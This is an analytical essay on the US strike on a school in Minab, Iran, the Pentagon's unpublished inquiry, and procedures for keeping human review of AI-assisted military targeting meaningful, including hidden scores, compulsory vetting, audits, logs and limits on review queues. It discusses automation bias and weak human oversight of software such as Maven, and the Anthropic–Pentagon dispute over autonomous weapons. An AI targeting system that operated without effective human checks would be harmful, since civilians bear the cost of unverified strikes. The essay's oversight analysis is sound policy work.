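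The finding that the United States failed to verify the target is well supported. Getting a new satellite image or searching the internet would have taken almost no effort, and there was time to do so because the target was a building and could not move. Human Rights Watch had reached the same view in March, when it wrote that the attack could not be reduced to a blameless mistake.

The finding of recklessness is harder to assess, because recklessness requires awareness and the mission attributes that awareness to a state. Between them, American agencies knew that the target database was unreliable, that somebody had seen changes at the site, and that the schedule was short. No individual is known to have been aware of all three. The analyst who recorded the changes is not known to have helped choose the target, and whoever approved the target may never have heard of the analyst's note.

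A prosecutor might have a better case against a senior commander who knew that target data were often old. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If a commander knew that and still attacked a thousand sites without ordering new checks of the buildings, he arguably accepted a substantial risk that some of them were civilian, even though he had no reason to think of this school in particular. Whether such recklessness is enough for a conviction is disputed, and an honest mistake of fact might still protect the officers below him.

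The mission classified the crime as an indiscriminate attack, which usually means an attack not directed at a specific military objective. But crews who aim at one building and hit it seem instead to have misidentified it. The classification makes more sense if an attacker who has not verified a target cannot claim to have directed the attack at a military objective. On that reading, a failure to verify matters more legally than it did in the Kunduz case, where the German prosecutor accepted a sincere belief based on one informant.

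The mission also gives a different account of the intelligence. According to Reuters, it found that the United States had relied on information suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old label on a building and are not reported to have mentioned a commander. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander would have seemed more credible if the database listed the building as the Guard's, but they involve different failures. If planners were targeting a commander, they had to confirm that he was there that morning and find out who was with him, and the attack may have been more urgent than a planned strike on a fixed site. They would also have had to weigh his death against the expected civilian harm, which they could not do properly without knowing that the building was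 full of children.

The American government rejected the findings without addressing this evidence. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that the United States had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism, and so gave the report no credibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, but in June he cited an investigation and said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is right, it does not rebut the mission's findings, because people can be reckless about a result they did not intend.

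### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's report could answer many of these questions. Some of its staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. The full inquiry began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. CNN had reported that the Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

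In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold back the report until at least after the November congressional elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). By then, more than 70 Democratic members of Congress had written to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and its results would come out when the time was right (РИА Новости, *Хегсет*, 2026).

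A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon can put off that deadline because it decides when the report is complete, and it has described the report as unfinished for months after its own officials considered it nearly done. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru. There was no sign of the report by early December.

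## Rules and procedures meant to keep human review effective

The law of war obliges attackers to verify their targets but leaves the procedure to each armed force. An officer may therefore comply with her force's rules while approving a target entry she hasn't read. Several procedures could make this harder, though they would take more time and staff.

### What American policy requires

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive last revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (May 2026) that the directive was still in effect and left the meaning of "appropriate" open. In June, President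 Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell in early September, and a new version could change these rules.

The quoted rule concerns how a weapon is designed, so a working "refuse" button could largely satisfy it even if nobody ever pressed it. The rule also concerns weapons, and the officer's software only fills a list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS, argues that software which merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that this requires a new definition. Agreement may be slow, since even the meaning of "autonomous weapons" is disputed, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes. Counting the officer's software as a weapon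 would bring it under the directive's reviews, but wouldn't give her more time or a better folder.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting manual without announcing it. The latest public edition dates from 2018, but Bloomberg saw a copy of the new one, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. It also describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on such decisions but doesn't provide them.

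Nonbinding rules depend on people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 artificial intelligence projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's nonbinding principles for responsible use, set out in a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but a force that stops monitoring its software won't notice when the software starts to fail.

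### The United Nations talks and a proposed moratorium

No treaty deals specifically with decision support. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states, campaigners and others met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military artificial intelligence. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch complains that earlier declarations on "responsible" use are so abstract that they may obscure states' existing duties.

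The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using any artificial intelligence system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale of these systems stay within what their users can mentally handle, and that nobody automates life-and-death decisions in practice while leaving a person formally in charge. The organisation also asks states to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviews after attacks. The ICRC asks that such systems leave combatants able to make the legal judgments themselves, which is compatible with continuing to use them.

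A moratorium would prevent the failures reported from Gaza, but its effect on a case like Minab depends on what "as the basis for" covers. If the phrase covers software that compares an old record with a new satellite image, the moratorium would remove a check that might have saved the school. A narrower version could ban software from nominating targets but allow its use to flag possible errors in targets that people have nominated. That would keep most of the protection, though armed forces would still object to losing the software's nominations.

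### The Anthropic dispute

Many proposals amount to keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the software's output has any effect. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little this requirement can settle. The company supplies its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. NDTV reports that Anthropic insisted the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Pete Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic". By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

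The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off a program its forces depend on in war, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how armies fight. The White House memorandum forbids arrangements that would let a supplier disable such a system, and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

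In public, though, the two sides sounded alike on who decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators, as Lyngaas reports. Claude's reported role in suggesting targets in Iran is compatible with Anthropic's condition as long as a person makes the final decision, and an officer formally makes that decision even when she approves her fortieth entry without opening it. The condition would matter a great deal if the Pentagon removed the officer altogether, which is a possibility under the new doctrine, but it doesn't make her read the folder. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

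### A first judgment without the score

A headquarters could keep the score from anchoring the officer's judgment by hiding it until she has read the folder and recorded what she thinks the building is. If this first reading takes ten minutes per target, doing it for 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or about 21 reviewers working an eight-hour shift.

Experimental support for having the reviewer record her own judgment before seeing the score is modest. Participants in the simulated drone missions gave their own answer first and still often deferred to the robot, though unlike her they had no folder to consult. The more certain benefit is that her superiors can see when she changes her mind. If she writes "probably a bakery" and then approves the target as a weapons store after seeing the score, they can ask what she learned in between. Over hundreds of entries, they can also count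 how often such changes were right in the cases where somebody later establishes the truth.

Hiding the number doesn't completely hide the recommendation, because a building reaches the reviewer's list only after someone or something has proposed it. Trainers could mix in buildings they know to be civilian, so that being on the list doesn't prove a building is a military target. They should do this only in exercises, using the same screens and pace as live review, because a mistaken approval in a live queue could get people killed.

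### Dated sources and compulsory vetting

A useful folder shows where each claim came from, when somebody last checked it, and the best evidence against it. This is meant to give reviewers something to compare a conclusion with, so they can question it. For the Minab school, the contrary evidence would have included the analyst's 2019 remarks. Showing a date costs almost nothing, but connecting the databases that hold such remarks is expensive.

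Contrary evidence is harder to display than dates, because somebody has to look for it. A line reading "no civilian use found" may reassure the officer even if nobody searched. The entry should instead name the sources staff searched and the date of the search.

Displaying a warning may not be enough, however. In July 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway (summarised in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the attack on the school. If they are right, the case that the attack was reckless is stronger than if the database had only been outdated. But the sources are anonymous,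 and officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

Under compulsory vetting, the software could block any record that nobody had checked for a year until an analyst had compared it with a recent image and at least one source from outside the database. At half an hour each, 1,000 records would take 500 hours, which 21 analysts could finish in three days. To leave time for the riskiest targets, a force could make vetting compulsory only for old records and for the kinds of building that civilians normally use. An urgent threat would justify an exception, signed by a named senior officer.

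The rule would also need people to carry it out. About 200 people once worked on the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, according to Straight Arrow News, and Central Command has since refilled only a handful of the posts it cut. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Some of these officials had worked on the programme, so they aren't neutral. Belgrade and Minab are better evidence, because a check against outside sources would very likely have found the mistake in each case. Neither case shows how many sound attacks such checks would delay.

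### Written reasons and a limit on the queue

Forms often make it harder to refuse a request than to approve it. For example, a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on equipment for shooting down drones requires any official who rejects a commander's request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't govern targeting, and the rule makes sense where officials have kept troops waiting for defences. If the same rule applied to a list of targets, it would push the reviewing officer towards approval.

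Requiring reasons for approvals as well as rejections would make the effort more equal. One or two sentences would be enough if they included a fact other than the score and its date, such as that a drone filmed crates on Monday night. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 approvals would take about 33 hours. The main risk is that officers may paste the same sentence into every entry or let the software write it, but an auditor can find identical sentences in seconds. Courts have long used written reasons to expose decisions with no real reasoning behind them. It is less certain that writing reasons makes officers more careful, since merely telling Skitka's participants to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

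A limit on reviews per shift addresses fatigue, which none of the other measures relieves and some make worse. The limit should count refusals too, because they take at least as much effort as approvals. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said his staff had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Under a limit, a headquarters without enough reviewers for that pace would have to attack fewer targets. Nobody has established the right limit, so a force would have to find its own by testing its reviewers late in a shift with cases whose answers it knows.

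### Audits, logs and the defence bill

Superiors look into refusals because whoever wanted the target complains. A careless approval draws no complaints before the attack, and often none afterward, so auditors should take a random sample of approved targets and investigate each one from scratch, before the attack if there is time.

The necessary sample size depends on how rare the mistakes are. If one approval in 20 is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain at least one mistake more than 99 per cent of the time. If one in 200 is wrong, the chance falls to about 39 per cent, so a clean audit of 100 targets is weak evidence about a list of several thousand. Auditors also need evidence the reviewer didn't have, or they will repeat her mistakes. The White House memorandum orders standard methods for testing artificial intelligence, which should help, but testing the software alone doesn't measure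 how well the officer and the software perform together.

Logs serve the investigators who come later. A good log would record:

- what was on the officer's screen, including the score, the threshold and the software version;
- the date of each source;
- any warning and how she answered it;
- how long the folder was open, and her reasons.

The Pentagon already requires something similar of its programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that treats code written by artificial intelligence as "unverified input" and requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Targeting logs would be more sensitive, since an enemy who stole them would learn how the force finds its targets. The logs also can't show that an officer read what she opened. Still, a good record can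 establish much of what happened, as the data tapes from the Vincennes did, and prevent the kind of gap left by the missing evidence about Chora.

Someone outside the command should hold the logs. The officer who led the Minab inquiry came from outside Central Command, but the findings he submitted in April were still under review at Central Command in late June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Congress may force their release through the annual defence bill, since both chambers' drafts sought the report. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so neither draft had yet created a duty to report. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according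 to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. The Minab report would explain one attack, but Congress would need regular figures on approvals, refusals and errors to know whether review works in general.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has reportedly adopted some of these measures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. Besides flagging flaws in the intelligence, the software now helps analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more open sources, such as public information about civilian activity nearby, and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before an attack.

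A second check helps only if it can catch errors that the first misses, which depends on the information it uses. The chance that both checks miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it when the first has. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong and each check, used alone, misses 40 per cent of these errors. If the checks fail independently, both miss 16 per cent of the errors, leaving 8 wrong targets. If the second check relies on the same records and misses every error the first missed, 20 remain, the same number as with one check.

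Using open sources is the most promising change because they can provide evidence independent of the official record. The people who listed the Minab school in a business directory, for example, had no connection with the American database. An algorithm that checks only the official record can detect contradictions within it, but not that a consistent record is false. Open sources also have gaps. A family sheltering in a warehouse won't appear in any directory, so finding nothing there doesn't show that a building is military.

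Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst takes a school off one list because of a warning and nobody corrects the record, the school can return on the next list as a military site. A specific person must be responsible for each warning and either fix the entry or explain in writing why it is right. This is more urgent because, by CNN's account, commanders overrode the old warnings, and they could override the new ones too.

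### The cost of slower review

The military objection to these procedures is that the delay they cause can also kill people. A launcher that stops for 15 minutes will be gone before an officer has read the folder without its score, waited for vetting and written her reasons, and its rockets may land on a town. In a long campaign, the side that decides faster can keep the initiative, and an enemy who cares less about civilians won't slow down either. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 British forces tested a system called ASGARD, which its promoters said could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. The new American doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems.

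This objection is strong for launchers, incoming missiles and troops under fire, where tests done in advance would have to replace the slower safeguards. It is weak for buildings that have been on a list for years. Reviewing those before a war takes staff time but doesn't sacrifice the initiative unless the war can't wait for the review. A list checked in January can be wrong by March, so staff would have to check it again shortly before the attack, which would still cause some delay.

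Separate rules for urgent targets also give officers facing a slow review a reason to call a target urgent when it isn't, as Colonel Klein's false report of enemy contact at Kunduz suggests. Auditors should therefore count how many targets each headquarters handles under the urgent rules, and check afterwards how many would still have been there the next day.
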